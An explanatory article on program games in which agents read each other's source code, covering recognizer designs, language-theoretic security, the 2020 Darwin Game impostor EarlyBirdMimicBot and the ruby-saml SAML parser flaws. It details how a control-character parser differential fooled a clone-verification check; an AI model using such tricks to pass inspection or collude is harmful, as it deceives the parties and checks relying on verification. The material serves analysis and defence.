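# Attacks on the code that source-reading agents use to recognize cooperators

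## Programs that read each other's source code before they play

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses the player's move. Each program receives the other program's source code as input, so its move can depend on how the other one works. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they allow cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts none. The cooperation depends on one routine, the recognizer, which inspects the other program (the opponent, whether friendly or hostile) and decides whether to treat it as a cooperator. Whoever wrote the opponent's code may profit if the recognizer decides wrongly.

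### The prisoner's dilemma with open source code

The standard example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). One can think of defecting as taking 1 point for oneself and of cooperating as handing 2 points to the other player. The agent's points come first in each cell:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
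| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one extra point whatever the other player does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, although they could have got 2 each by cooperating. A promise to cooperate does not help, since each player still gains by breaking it.

Source code can serve as a binding promise. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A player can therefore submit a program that cooperates on a condition, and the opponent can check that condition before it moves. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. He proved that the prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium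 in which both sides cooperate. More generally, he proved that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold that player to.

This situation could arise in practice. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations and publishes the system's code so that other donors can condition their own giving on it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models asked to write programs for such games build routines that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that full access is still a strong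 assumption. Outsiders can often query a deployed model without seeing its weights.

### Comparing the text

The oldest recognizer checks whether the opponent is an exact copy. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz used it in his proof. It got the name CliqueBot from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*:

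```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return C
    return D
```

The program needs its own text for the comparison. Either the rules of the game supply it, or the author writes a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

Two CliqueBots have identical source code, so they cooperate and earn 2 points each. If one player submits different code, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

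A CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so even harmless differences in the code can make two programs meant to cooperate defect on each other. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of an extra space. Reversing the order of the two cases, as in "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", has the same effect. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but a person would have to judge each one in advance, and the program still couldn't assess an opponent that wasn't on the list.

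### Searching for a proof

A recognizer can ignore how the opponent's code is written and ask what the code does. FairBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a fairly small program, the proof checker, can decide mechanically whether the proof is valid. The original FairBot searches without limit, which no real computer can do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give a version that runs through every text up to a length of *k* characters:

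```
FairBot(opponent):
    for text in all_texts_up_to(k):
        if checker_accepts(text, "opponent cooperates with FairBot"):
            return C
    return D
```

They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and other papers use that name for the same agent.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever P is provable, and the system can prove this from the code. So the system proves P, both programs find the proof, and both cooperate. The result still holds when proofs have a length limit, provided *k* is large enough.

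The proof-length limit matters in simpler cases too. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror-image agent that cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because even the trivial proof that this program defects is longer than that. It finds the proof and defects if the limit is raised to a billion.

The spacing and word order of an opponent's code do not affect FairBot's decision. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, under certain conditions, use different formal systems. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof checker accepts only proofs of true statements.

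### Running the opponent

The third approach is to run the opponent's code and see which move it outputs. A recognizer that does this is called a simulator. The opponent's code runs inside or alongside the agent's own process and memory, which are called the host. When two naive simulators meet, they never finish, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired this with a small amount of chance. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent against itself and copies the result:

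```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating, and every program above that level copies the move. The chain ends with probability 1, and both players cooperate. The chain takes 1/ε program runs on average, so ε = 0.05 means an average of 20 runs, though it occasionally takes far more. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

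The random cooperation lowers the agent's score against a program that always defects. At ε = 0.05 the agent averages 0.95 points against it, where plain defection would have secured 1. The defector collects 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε, or 1.10 at ε = 0.05. It would have earned 2 points by cooperating. Defecting becomes as good as cooperating only at ε = 1/2, so opponents have no reason to defect when ε is small.

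### Why one agent may carry several recognizers

Independently written agents will not all use the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asked which of these programs cooperate with each other. CliqueBot defects against all the others, and they defect against it in return. FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other, even though their code has nothing in common. This again follows from Löb's theorem. The ε-grounded program provably cooperates with any FairBot that cooperates with it, so a FairBot can treat it much like a copy of itself.

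In theory, an agent with either of these two methods could manage without the rest, but in practice each method has weaknesses. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas running the network is easy. Simulation works only if the opponent finishes in reasonable time, though, and the simple version breaks down with three players, because each program then runs two others and the number of simulations multiplies. Text comparison recognizes almost no cooperators, but it is very fast and requires no theory of what the code does.

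An author who expects to meet strangers' programs therefore has some reason to include all three checks. The program compares first, then looks for a proof, then simulates, and cooperates if any check succeeds. This lets it cooperate with more programs. Three routines instead of one also process the stranger's code.

### What the opponent's author controls

Whoever writes the opposing program chooses every byte that the recognizer reads, and may know the recognizer's code while doing so. The definition of a program equilibrium already covers this, because it requires that no program do better against the one submitted, including programs designed to exploit a bug in the recognizer.

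Theorists deal with such programs by assuming that the machinery works. Tennenholtz uses a small language without loops, in which every program halts, and gives players who submit faulty programs a payoff lower than any in the game. Critch and colleagues write out all their agents in full but leave the proof checker as a stub with a description of what it should do. Duclaux and colleagues, who verified their results with the proof-checking software Lean, assume that the agents' proof system proves only true statements and that all programs halt against each other. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined if the programs never finish. These assumptions are reasonable for mathematics about equilibria, but they are also places where an agent built for real use could be attacked.

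An inspection can go wrong in four ways.

- **False acceptance.** The recognizer approves an opponent that then defects. The agent gets 0 where defecting would have earned it 1, and the opponent gets 3. Honest cooperation would have paid the opponent 2, so the incentive to cheat is one point per game.
- **False rejection.** The recognizer refuses an opponent that would have cooperated. If the opponent's cooperation was conditional, as with all the programs above, both sides usually end up with 1 instead of 2. This needs no attacker, as CliqueBot and the extra space show.
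- **Loss of control of the host.** The opponent's code gets out of the role of material under inspection and acts on the agent itself, for example by changing the move that the agent returns. The damage can go beyond the payoff table, to whatever files, keys or network connections the host can reach.
- **Exhaustion.** The inspection uses up its budget, meaning the time, steps or memory that the agent allows for it, before reaching an answer. What this costs depends on the agent's fallback move and on how the rules treat a program that never answers.

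### Two tournaments with readable source code

Participants on the web forum LessWrong have twice competed in contests where programs could read their opponents' code. Both contests left a public record of what people wrote when they could gain by fooling an opponent's code for recognizing cooperators, or by keeping their own from being fooled.

Alex Mennen organized the earlier tournament, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in 2013. His summary, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, lists 21 entries. Each was a single function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp in which programs have the same form as ordinary data, so one program can easily take another apart or run it. Every entry played one round against each of the others. A program received its opponent's source code but not its own, so entrants who wanted their program to compare the two had to write a quine, a program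 that can reproduce its own source code. The rules forbade reading and writing files and limited each person to one entry.

Each program had 10 seconds to return C or D. A program that returned anything else, crashed or timed out received the payoff of a cooperator, and its opponent received what it would have earned against a defector. On the payoffs above, a program that stalls against a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 1. A program that stalls against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain by stalling or by making an opponent stall. It did not quite succeed, because the highest total won the contest. A defector earns 1 point whether its rival defects or times out, but the rival gets 1 for defecting and 0 for timing out, so a defector could improve its ranking by making rivals time out.

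The pseudonymous organizer lsusr ran the other contest in 2020 and published its rules as *The Darwin Game*. The bots were written in Python 3 or in Hy, a Lisp dialect that runs on Python, and could import standard libraries. They played a repeated game in which both bots chose a whole number from 0 to 5 each turn. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each bot scored its own number, and otherwise neither scored. Two bots could share the points by taking turns playing 2 and 3. A bot that always played 3 did well against opponents that played 2 or less but scored nothing against another bot that did the same. Each pairing lasted at least 100 turns, and the bots had no information about when it would end.

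Every player began with 100 copies of a bot in a common pool, and lsusr paired the bots at random. A bot's share of all the points in one round became its share of the pool in the next, so successful bots multiplied and weak ones died out. Copies of the same bot automatically recognized each other and received the maximum, 2.5 points each per turn, which made an early lead valuable. Bots could call a function that returned the opponent's source code, and they had access to the round number. Players could also make agreements outside the game.

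The penalty for using too much computing time was far harsher than in 2013. If any copy of a bot exceeded the time limit, lsusr would disqualify the whole program and restart the game without it. A bot that simulated its opponents risked disqualification if one of them contained code that would not finish.

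## Source code as untrusted input: the view from language-theoretic security

An opponent's source file is untrusted input, meaning data that may have been written to make the program reading it misbehave. Browsers, mail programs and PDF viewers read such data constantly, and a group of security researchers has a theory, called language-theoretic security (LangSec), of why these programs so often fail to handle it safely. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody can in practice secure a system whose valid inputs are hard to parse (break into parts and check against the rules of their format). On its face, this is a problem for agents that take whole programs as input.

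### Inputs as a formal language

Theorists call any set of strings a "language." A program's valid inputs form a language, even if nobody wrote down its rules, and the code that accepts or rejects inputs is a recognizer for that language. In a source-reading agent, the recognizer's language is the set of source texts of all programs that cooperate with the agent.

Some languages are much harder to recognize than others. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted them into classes, each of which takes a more powerful machine than the one below it:

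- A **regular** language needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input is.
- A **context-free** language can have brackets inside brackets to any depth. Its recognizer needs a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item stored last. The language is *deterministic* context-free if the recognizer never has to guess how to continue.
- A **context-sensitive** language can make one part of the input depend on another, as when a number announces how many characters follow. Its recognizer needs memory in proportion to the input.
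- A **Turing-recognizable** language may need a general computer with unlimited memory. Some program will eventually say yes to every string in the language, but on other strings it may run forever.

Two questions apply to each class. The membership question is whether a given string belongs to the language. The equivalence question is whether two grammars (sets of rules) describe the same language. A question is decidable if some program always halts with the right answer. The running times below come from a 2026 survey by Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, in *Seventy Years of Parsing*.

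| Class | Example | Membership decidable? | Equivalence decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Web addresses | Yes, in time proportional to length | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | JSON, Lisp's bracketed expressions | Yes, in time proportional to length | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Palindromes | Yes, in time up to the cube of the length | No |
| Context-sensitive | "3aaa" is valid, "2aaa" is not | Yes, but the time can grow exponentially | No |
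| Turing-recognizable | Programs that halt | No | No |

Equivalence is decidable for deterministic context-free languages, a result that won Géraud Sénizergues the Gödel Prize, but not for context-free languages in general. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, advise designers to keep input formats at or below the deterministic context-free class mainly for this reason. Most systems contain several parsers for the same format, and above that class no program can check in every case that they agree.

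### Weird machines

LangSec treats an attack as a program written in the form of input. When an input breaks the conditions that the code handling it relies on, the code enters states its author never planned for, and pieces of it start to work as instructions that an attacker can combine. Sassaman and colleagues call the collection of these pieces a "weird machine", which runs the crafted input as its program.

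Momot and colleagues give an example from Adobe Reader. One compressed image format includes instructions that move the current drawing position. The software did not check that the position stayed inside the picture, so an image file could make it write pixel values anywhere in memory. A source-reading agent gives an attacker more to exploit than an image viewer does, because the opponent's file may influence its parser, proof search and interpreter.

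### LangSec's rules for handling input

Sassaman and colleagues derive two principles. The first is to keep the input language as weak as the task allows, because a stronger language gives whoever writes the input more computing power inside the system. Their example is SQL, the database query language, which was context-free until a clause for recursive queries made it Turing-complete, or able to express any computation. Many developers screen SQL with regular expressions. These search patterns can describe only regular languages, which are simpler than context-free ones, so the screening was inadequate even before SQL became Turing-complete. They recommend defining a small, safe subset of SQL for each application and generating a parser from its grammar.

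One entry in the 2013 tournament had a similar mismatch between filter and language. According to a participant who commented on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the entry searched its opponent's source for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". It cooperated with one program because that program contained "quine", even though the program defected against everybody. It would also have cooperated with a plain defector, because the defector's source would have contained none of the words. The entry finished last of 21, with 20 points.

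The second principle is that all parsers of a language must be equivalent. If two parsers interpret the same bytes differently (a parser differential), an attacker can get one interpretation approved and the other used, as when a certificate authority and a browser find different website names in the same certificate. LangSec conflicts here with Postel's law, an old maxim of internet engineering that programs should be liberal in what they accept from others, because programs that tolerate malformed input tend to do so in different ways.

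Momot and colleagues add that a program should recognize the whole input before it processes any of it. They call the opposite "shotgun parsing", where checks are scattered through the processing code. When a late check fails, the program has already acted on part of a bad input. An agent that follows the rule would parse the opponent's entire file, and reject it if anything fell outside the grammar, before starting a proof search or running any of its code.

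Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016, and estimated that a design following LangSec principles would have averted 35 of them. They advocate the method and made this judgement in hindsight, but their exclusions are plausible, being mostly flaws in the cryptography itself or in the handling of simultaneous operations.

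Rejecting invalid input does not help when the dangerous input is valid. Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues (2021), in *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate*, reviewed ten vulnerabilities from the summer of 2020 and found several of this kind. One was a correctly formatted photograph that made some Android phones restart endlessly when set as wallpaper. Dangerous but valid input is a greater worry for program games than invalid input, because a hostile opponent will usually be a valid program. Ali and colleagues also report that developers had hardly adopted LangSec and that nobody had studied how usable its tools are.

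### Why no test recognizes every cooperator

An agent can check the form of an opponent's code quite easily, but finding out what the code will do is much harder. Scheme programs, like those of 2013, consist of nested bracketed expressions, whose syntax is deterministic context-free. Lucas and colleagues describe the same divide in PDF files, which can contain JavaScript. A viewer can check the script's syntax, but whether the script will run without error is undecidable.

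The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "cooperates with me", rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose an agent had a perfect test that always halted. Take any program P and any input *i*, and build this opponent:

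```
T(opponent):
    run P on i
    return C
```

T cooperates with the agent if P halts on *i*, and otherwise it never returns a move. Applying the perfect test to T would therefore show whether P halts on *i*. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case, so the perfect test cannot exist.

One can also construct an opponent that a given recognizer gets wrong. Suppose the recognizer always halts and involves no chance. The opponent receives the agent's source code, so it can run that recognizer on itself and do the reverse:

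```
Contrary(opponent):
    if recognizer_of(opponent) accepts my_source:
        return D
    return C
```

If the recognizer accepts Contrary, Contrary defects, so the acceptance was false. If the recognizer rejects Contrary, Contrary cooperates, so the rejection was false. A recognizer that never accepts wrongly must therefore reject at least one true cooperator. In fact it must reject infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table of exceptions and obtain the perfect test that Rice ruled out.

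Time limits don't change the problem much. In a contest like that of 2013, with 10 seconds per program, "returns C within 10 seconds" is decidable, because one can run the program for 10 seconds and see what it returns. But the agent must also finish within 10 seconds. Contrary takes only slightly longer than the recognizer it runs, so it still works against any recognizer that finishes slightly before the limit.

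The theorem doesn't tell us how often a recognizer will err on the opponents it actually meets. Contrary has no reason to exist outside the proof: against a recognizer that never accepts wrongly, it cooperates with an agent that defects and earns 0. Authors who want to cooperate can write code that is easy to recognize, and FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot do recognize each other. The practical question is which errors each recognizer makes. The table treats proof search and simulation both with and without a budget:

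| Recognizer | What it accepts | Does the test always halt? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (CliqueBot) | Exact copies of its own source | Yes, quickly | Rejects every cooperator with different text. Accepts a defector if the text it compares is not the code that runs. |
| Proof search up to *k* characters (FairBot) | Programs with a proof of cooperation that short | Yes, but the number of texts to try grows exponentially with *k* | Rejects cooperators whose proofs are longer or don't exist. Accepts a defector if the proof checker has a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. |
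| Proof search without a limit | Programs with any proof of cooperation | No, only if a proof exists | Searches forever when there is no proof. |
| Simulation without a limit (ε-grounded FairBot) | Programs that return C when run, plus any program with probability ε | No, only if the opponent halts | Hangs on an opponent that never finishes. Accepts one that cooperates in the simulation and defects in the game. |
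| Simulation with a limit | Programs that return C in time | Yes | Rejects slow cooperators if its fallback move is to defect. Can still misjudge an opponent that behaves differently in the simulation. |

Only the proof-based recognizers can justify accepting an agent as a cooperator by reasoning about its code, but they reject many cooperators and depend on a correct proof checker.

### Keeping the input language weak

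*Language-theoretic Security*, a summary of LangSec by its proponents, holds that if a program's valid inputs form an undecidable language, no amount of checking code or testing will secure the program. This first principle of LangSec seems to rule out program games altogether, because the opponents are Turing-complete by design and use that power to inspect the agent in turn.

Momot and colleagues cite cases that support this view. The search engine Elasticsearch let users submit queries as scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language. Its developers tried to filter out dangerous scripts but left in reflection, a feature that lets a program access its own environment, and outsiders could use it to run any code on the server. Contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum are also written in a Turing-complete language, and the platform charges a fee for every operation. The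 fee limited how many operations a contract could run, but not what those operations could do. In 2016 an attacker used recursive calls to take a large sum from an investment fund called The DAO.

Still, an agent need not accept every program its opponents could write. CliqueBot can be given any file but accepts exactly one string, which is about as weak as a language can get. FairBot with a length limit also accepts a decidable set of programs. Both designs follow Sassaman and colleagues' advice for SQL, which is to pick out a subset that the recognizer can handle. The drawback is that they reject some cooperators. Restricting the accepted programs protects a simulator much less, because it has to execute the code before it can decide whether to accept it.

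The organizers of a game could instead restrict the language everyone writes in. After the 2013 tournament, one participant proposed a dialect of Python that would forbid side effects, such as writing to global variables, and tricks such as inspecting the stack. Another preferred a very restricted Scheme with one way to set variables and one kind of loop. A third asked about a language that allowed only primitive recursion, in which every program halts because the number of passes through a loop is fixed before the loop starts.

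A reply objected that many entrants had their programs simulate opponents, and that a language limited to primitive recursion cannot simulate arbitrary programs written in it. The objection is correct for a complete interpreter. If a language in which every program halts had an interpreter for itself, one could write a program that runs the interpreter on its own code and returns the opposite move, so it would return C exactly when it returns D. But primitive recursion is enough to run any program for a stated number of steps, and a simulator in a real contest needs a step limit anyway.

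Tennenholtz had already shown, using a language without loops, that programs guaranteed to halt can cooperate. The restriction ensures that no opponent runs forever, although a program may still run for billions of years before halting. A perfect recognizer remains impossible because entrants write their agents in the restricted language too. No agent can run every possible opponent to the end, and an author can still build a given agent's recognizer into a program like Contrary. One commenter noted that Scheme had already put many people off entering, and a specially cut-down language might deter more.

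Proof certificates are another option. The opponent supplies a proof that it will cooperate, and the agent only has to check that proof, which is decidable whatever the opponent's code can do. Lucas and colleagues describe a smaller advantage of the same kind in parsing. Finding a parse for an arbitrary context-free language can take cubic time in the length of the input, whereas checking a supplied parse takes linear time.

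### A message language that agents can safely extend

*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026), a paper at the 2026 LangSec workshop, applies these principles to messages between AI agents. Agents from different makers need to add new vocabulary as they go, but unrestricted additions can push the language into a class where messages can't be fully validated. The Common Business Communication Language, or CBCL, has eight built-in message types, such as "tell" and "ask". Agents can define further types in bundles called dialects and send the definitions to each other as ordinary messages, so the same parser reads the definitions and all other messages.

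Before an agent installs a dialect, it checks three rules:

1. No definition may refer to itself, either directly or through other definitions.
2. The dialect must declare limits on its use of resources. They may not exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of verification time.
3. No dialect may redefine any of the eight built-in types.

A new message type is only a template that the agent fills in once to get a built-in message. Every message in a dialect begins with a marker and the dialect's name, so the parser can always determine which rules apply. This keeps the language deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. O'Connor proved this in Lean and also proved that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows. In tests, the software rejected or stopped a definition that would have expanded itself forever, an attempt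 to redefine "tell", and messages with excessive nesting or output. Checking a new definition took about a millionth of a second.

The proofs apply to the Lean version, from which O'Connor extracted a working parser. The faster version for everyday use is a separate Rust program, and confidence in it comes from testing it against the Lean parser. A dialect is also tightly limited in what it can express. It cannot add up the items on an invoice of variable length, or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation.

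CBCL could give players in a program game a safe way to exchange offers. Every correct parser would read "I will cooperate if you do" as the same message, in bounded time, but CBCL does not guarantee that two agents mean the same thing by it or that the sender will act on it. A player also could not write FairBot or a simulator as a dialect, because the templates allow no loops, recursion or reflection. Agents that need these features have to implement them outside CBCL, where its proofs no longer apply.

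## Text comparison and the false clone of 2020

A hostile author has almost no way to exploit an exact text comparison. To fool CliqueBot, an attacker would need the game to run something other than the text CliqueBot compared, which a careful organizer can prevent.

The same strictness makes the comparison easy to break by accident. A stray space can break it, and so can a text editor that turns tabs into spaces or a Windows computer that ends each line with two characters where Linux uses one. Authors therefore relax the comparison. They may normalize both texts (convert them to a standard form) before comparing them, or exempt a section of the file where each author can write freely. Either way, the recognizer accepts many texts instead of one, and an attacker can pick the most useful of them.

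The recognizer accepts every text whose normalized form matches that of its own source, so normalization is safe only if texts with the same normalized form also run in the same way. Deleting blank lines from a Python program nearly always meets this condition, but deleting the spaces at the start of each line does not, because Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong to which function. Failing the condition creates a parser differential between the normalizer and the interpreter, of the kind LangSec warns against.

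### The CloneBot pact

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in lsusr's 2020 tournament. A participant called Vanilla_cabs invited others to submit a common program, CloneBot, which would share points with its clones and play more and more greedily against everyone else. In an earlier tournament of the same type, a similar group had nearly won before one of its members played both sides. Vanilla_cabs thought readable source code solved this problem, and wrote "No way to cheat that!" in the comments on *The Darwin Game*, because each bot could check that its opponent had the same code.

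The clones would not share all their code, because members wanted a chance to win individually. The pact would end at round 90, and from then on each clone would call a function named the payload, which its author could write freely and whose contents the clone check ignored. Two clones also compared their payloads to decide who would play 3 first, since they shared the points by alternating 2 and 3. Identical programs would have had nothing to tell them apart, and lsusr had declined to provide a tie-breaker.

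Ten players joined. Eight of them submitted clones, one submitted nothing, and the tenth, Multicore, submitted an impostor.

Early versions of the check had a simpler hole. The exempt part ran to the end of the file, and in Python a later definition can override an earlier one, so a member could copy the approved code and then override it below the payload. Two members, Taleuntum and philh, noticed this and kept quiet because they meant to use it. Vanilla_cabs had left the hole open on purpose, to find out who could be trusted to look for subtler ones. Of the three people who saw the code early, only Lanrian reported the hole, and by then Vanilla_cabs had become suspicious of Lanrian over an unrelated suggestion.

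Vanilla_cabs released the final check on the Friday before the deadline. It worked in three steps:

1. Normalize both files. The check replaced each tab with four spaces, cut the text into lines with a standard Python function called `splitlines`, and joined the lines again with ordinary line breaks.
2. Compare everything before the payload. The two normalized texts had to be identical.
3. Inspect the indentation after that point. Every line had to begin with at least eight spaces, which kept it inside the payload function and prevented new definitions below.

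### How EarlyBirdMimicBot passed the check

Multicore asked to join after Vanilla_cabs announced that the code would stay private. The group was close to its minimum of six members, so Vanilla_cabs felt unable to refuse. Multicore wanted a bot that the clones would recognize as a clone but that would follow a different strategy against all other bots. Getting past the check took more than eight hours.

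Multicore first looked for a character that Python treats as a line break but the check does not. Multicore tried the form feed, an old printer code, but `splitlines` turned it into an ordinary line break, which exposed the hidden line. Multicore then read the C code of Python's lexer, the part that divides source text into lines and words, for another way to end a line or reduce its indentation undetected, and found none. Mixing tabs and spaces looked more promising, since the check counted each tab as four spaces and Python might count differently, but Python 3 rejects files whose meaning depends on the width of a tab. Multicore thought the trick might have worked in Python 2.

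The next morning Multicore looked instead for a character that the check treats as a line break and Python does not. The group separator, a control character for dividing data records, is one. `splitlines` splits the text there, but Python allows the character inside a comment, which runs to the end of the line. Multicore found the first comment in the function that chooses CloneBot's move and replaced every line break after it in the shared code with a group separator. Python then treated the rest of the shared code as part of that comment.

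| Part of the file | How the clone check treated it | How Python treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code before the comment | Code identical to a clone's | The same code |
| Shared code after the comment | Code identical to a clone's | One long comment, which it skipped |
| Multicore's own code | An exempt payload for use after round 90 | The rest of the move function, which it ran every turn |

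The bot, EarlyBirdMimicBot, passed Vanilla_cabs's checking tool. Multicore still worried that other software would tidy the file along the way, and got lsusr to promise to preserve the special characters.

Few in the group expected this. Philh, who had looked for another vulnerability after the first was fixed, estimated a 5% chance that any accepted clone would misbehave. Measure, a participant outside the pact, had been warier and, according to *The Darwin Game*'s report on the opening rounds, had publicly asked how surprised the members would be if somebody bypassed the code check.

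### What the false clone gained

EarlyBirdMimicBot shared points with the clones as a real clone would, and both sides earned an average of 2.5 points per turn. It broke the pact by continuing to cooperate with any willing outsider, while the clones became steadily more aggressive towards other bots from round 10 on. According to one commenter, the clones and the outsiders weakened each other while the impostor gained from both. Accepting the impostor hurt the clones indirectly, because a rival that earned more elsewhere would crowd them out of the pool.

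There are three sets of results because lsusr found mistakes in the first two runs. One run left out the entry AbstractSpyTreeBot, which lsusr had disqualified in error. In the other, *The Mutant Game*, one bug in the game engine gave bots their own previous move instead of their opponent's, and a second kept the round number at 0, so the pact never expired.

| Run | EarlyBirdMimicBot | The eight real clones |
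|---|---|---|
| Official | Took the lead in rounds 21–40 and won outright | Died out before round 90 |
| Unofficial, without AbstractSpyTreeBot | First of the four bots still alive at round 500 | All dead by round 60 |
| *The Mutant Game* | In first place at round 30, extinct at round 243 | One of them, CliqueZviBot, won |

Other features of the bot also contributed to its official victory. In early rounds it gave way to stubborn attackers instead of fighting them for nothing, which helped it build a lead. Its most elaborate feature, a simulator for exploiting simple opponents, mattered little. Multicore later found that the bot had simulated only two accomplices, which other players had submitted to feed it points. In the comments on the final results in *The Darwin Game*, Multicore guessed that the best new entry for the same pool would be another mimic with a stronger opening, and wondered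 who would have won without EarlyBirdMimicBot. That result would better show how much the false identity was worth.

### Ideas for a repair

The members discussed repairs after Multicore explained the trick. One member had earlier suggested requiring the whole payload to fit on a single line, with semicolons between statements. Vanilla_cabs had feared that this rule would lead some members to submit invalid bots. The rule also probably would not have been enough, since the trick altered the shared code and not the payload.

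Another proposal was to stop using `splitlines`. But the check still had to find the lines after the payload to measure their indentation, and it had to handle the different line endings of Windows and Linux, which was one reason for normalizing. One member pointed out that a replacement could easily have the opposite flaw and miss line breaks that Python recognizes.

A stricter check would have rejected unusual characters instead of converting them. If it had allowed only letters, digits, punctuation, spaces and one kind of line break, it would have rejected the group separator along with the form feed and the tab. Such a rule normally causes false rejections, but it would have caused few here because members could run the checking tool before submitting and correct their files.

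All of these repairs keep custom code for reading Python alongside the real parser. The more general rule is to check the same parsed program that the game will execute. Python's standard library can turn source code into a syntax tree, a structured description of the program without its spacing or comments. EarlyBirdMimicBot's tree would have lacked most of the move function, so comparing trees would have exposed it.

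An agent can't always follow this rule on its own, because the organizer's engine runs the opponent and may use a different version of the language. Ideally the engine would parse each file once, give the tree to the opponents and execute that same tree. In 2020 the bots could request their opponent's source only as text.

### Two parsers in a login system

The same mistake occurred in ruby-saml, a library that lets Ruby programs accept logins through SAML. In this standard, a central login server sends a service a signed XML document that names the user. The service must verify the signature and read the name. Ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for different parts of this work, and GitHub Security Lab reported that the same query could return different parts of the document in the two parsers.

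An attacker could therefore build a document in which the genuine signature did not cover the identity that the library accepted. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, an attacker with one valid signature made with the targeted organization's key could log in as any of its users. The signature served the same purpose here as CloneBot's text comparison. It was authentic, but it covered something other than what the program went on to use.

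OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists versions 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 as fixed. The fix in 1.12.4 was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes the remaining flaw as another disagreement between the same two parsers. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) dates that finding to December, nine months after the original announcement, and lists version 1.18.0 as unaffected.

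Normalization caused another flaw in the same library. XML software puts a document into a standard form before computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the text. Averlon's *CVE-2025-66568* describes how the normalizer could return an empty text when it received invalid XML, and ruby-saml then computed the hash of that empty text as if normalization had succeeded. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* used several such inconsistencies to get past SAML logins in both Ruby and PHP. A recognizer should reject the opponent when normalization fails, and never compare whatever text is left over.

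### Hashes, syntax trees and free sections

Designers who want something more practical than a raw text comparison have a few options:

| Method | Differences it tolerates | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | None | Trivial changes cause false rejections |
| Hash of the exact text | None | The same |
| Normalized text with a free section | Whatever the normalizer removes, and anything in the free section | The normalizer and the interpreter disagree, or the free section gets out of its place |
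| Syntax tree | Spacing, comments, line endings | The agent and the game use different parsers, or a program acts on its own comments |

Hashing saves space but doesn't make the comparison more tolerant. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint, so an agent can store a long list of approved programs compactly. However, two different programs can't simply list each other, because adding a fingerprint to one file changes that file's own fingerprint, which the other file would then have to update, and so on. Programmers could leave the list out of the hashed text, but the hash would then not cover the list, and the recognizer would have to check that it contains only fingerprints.

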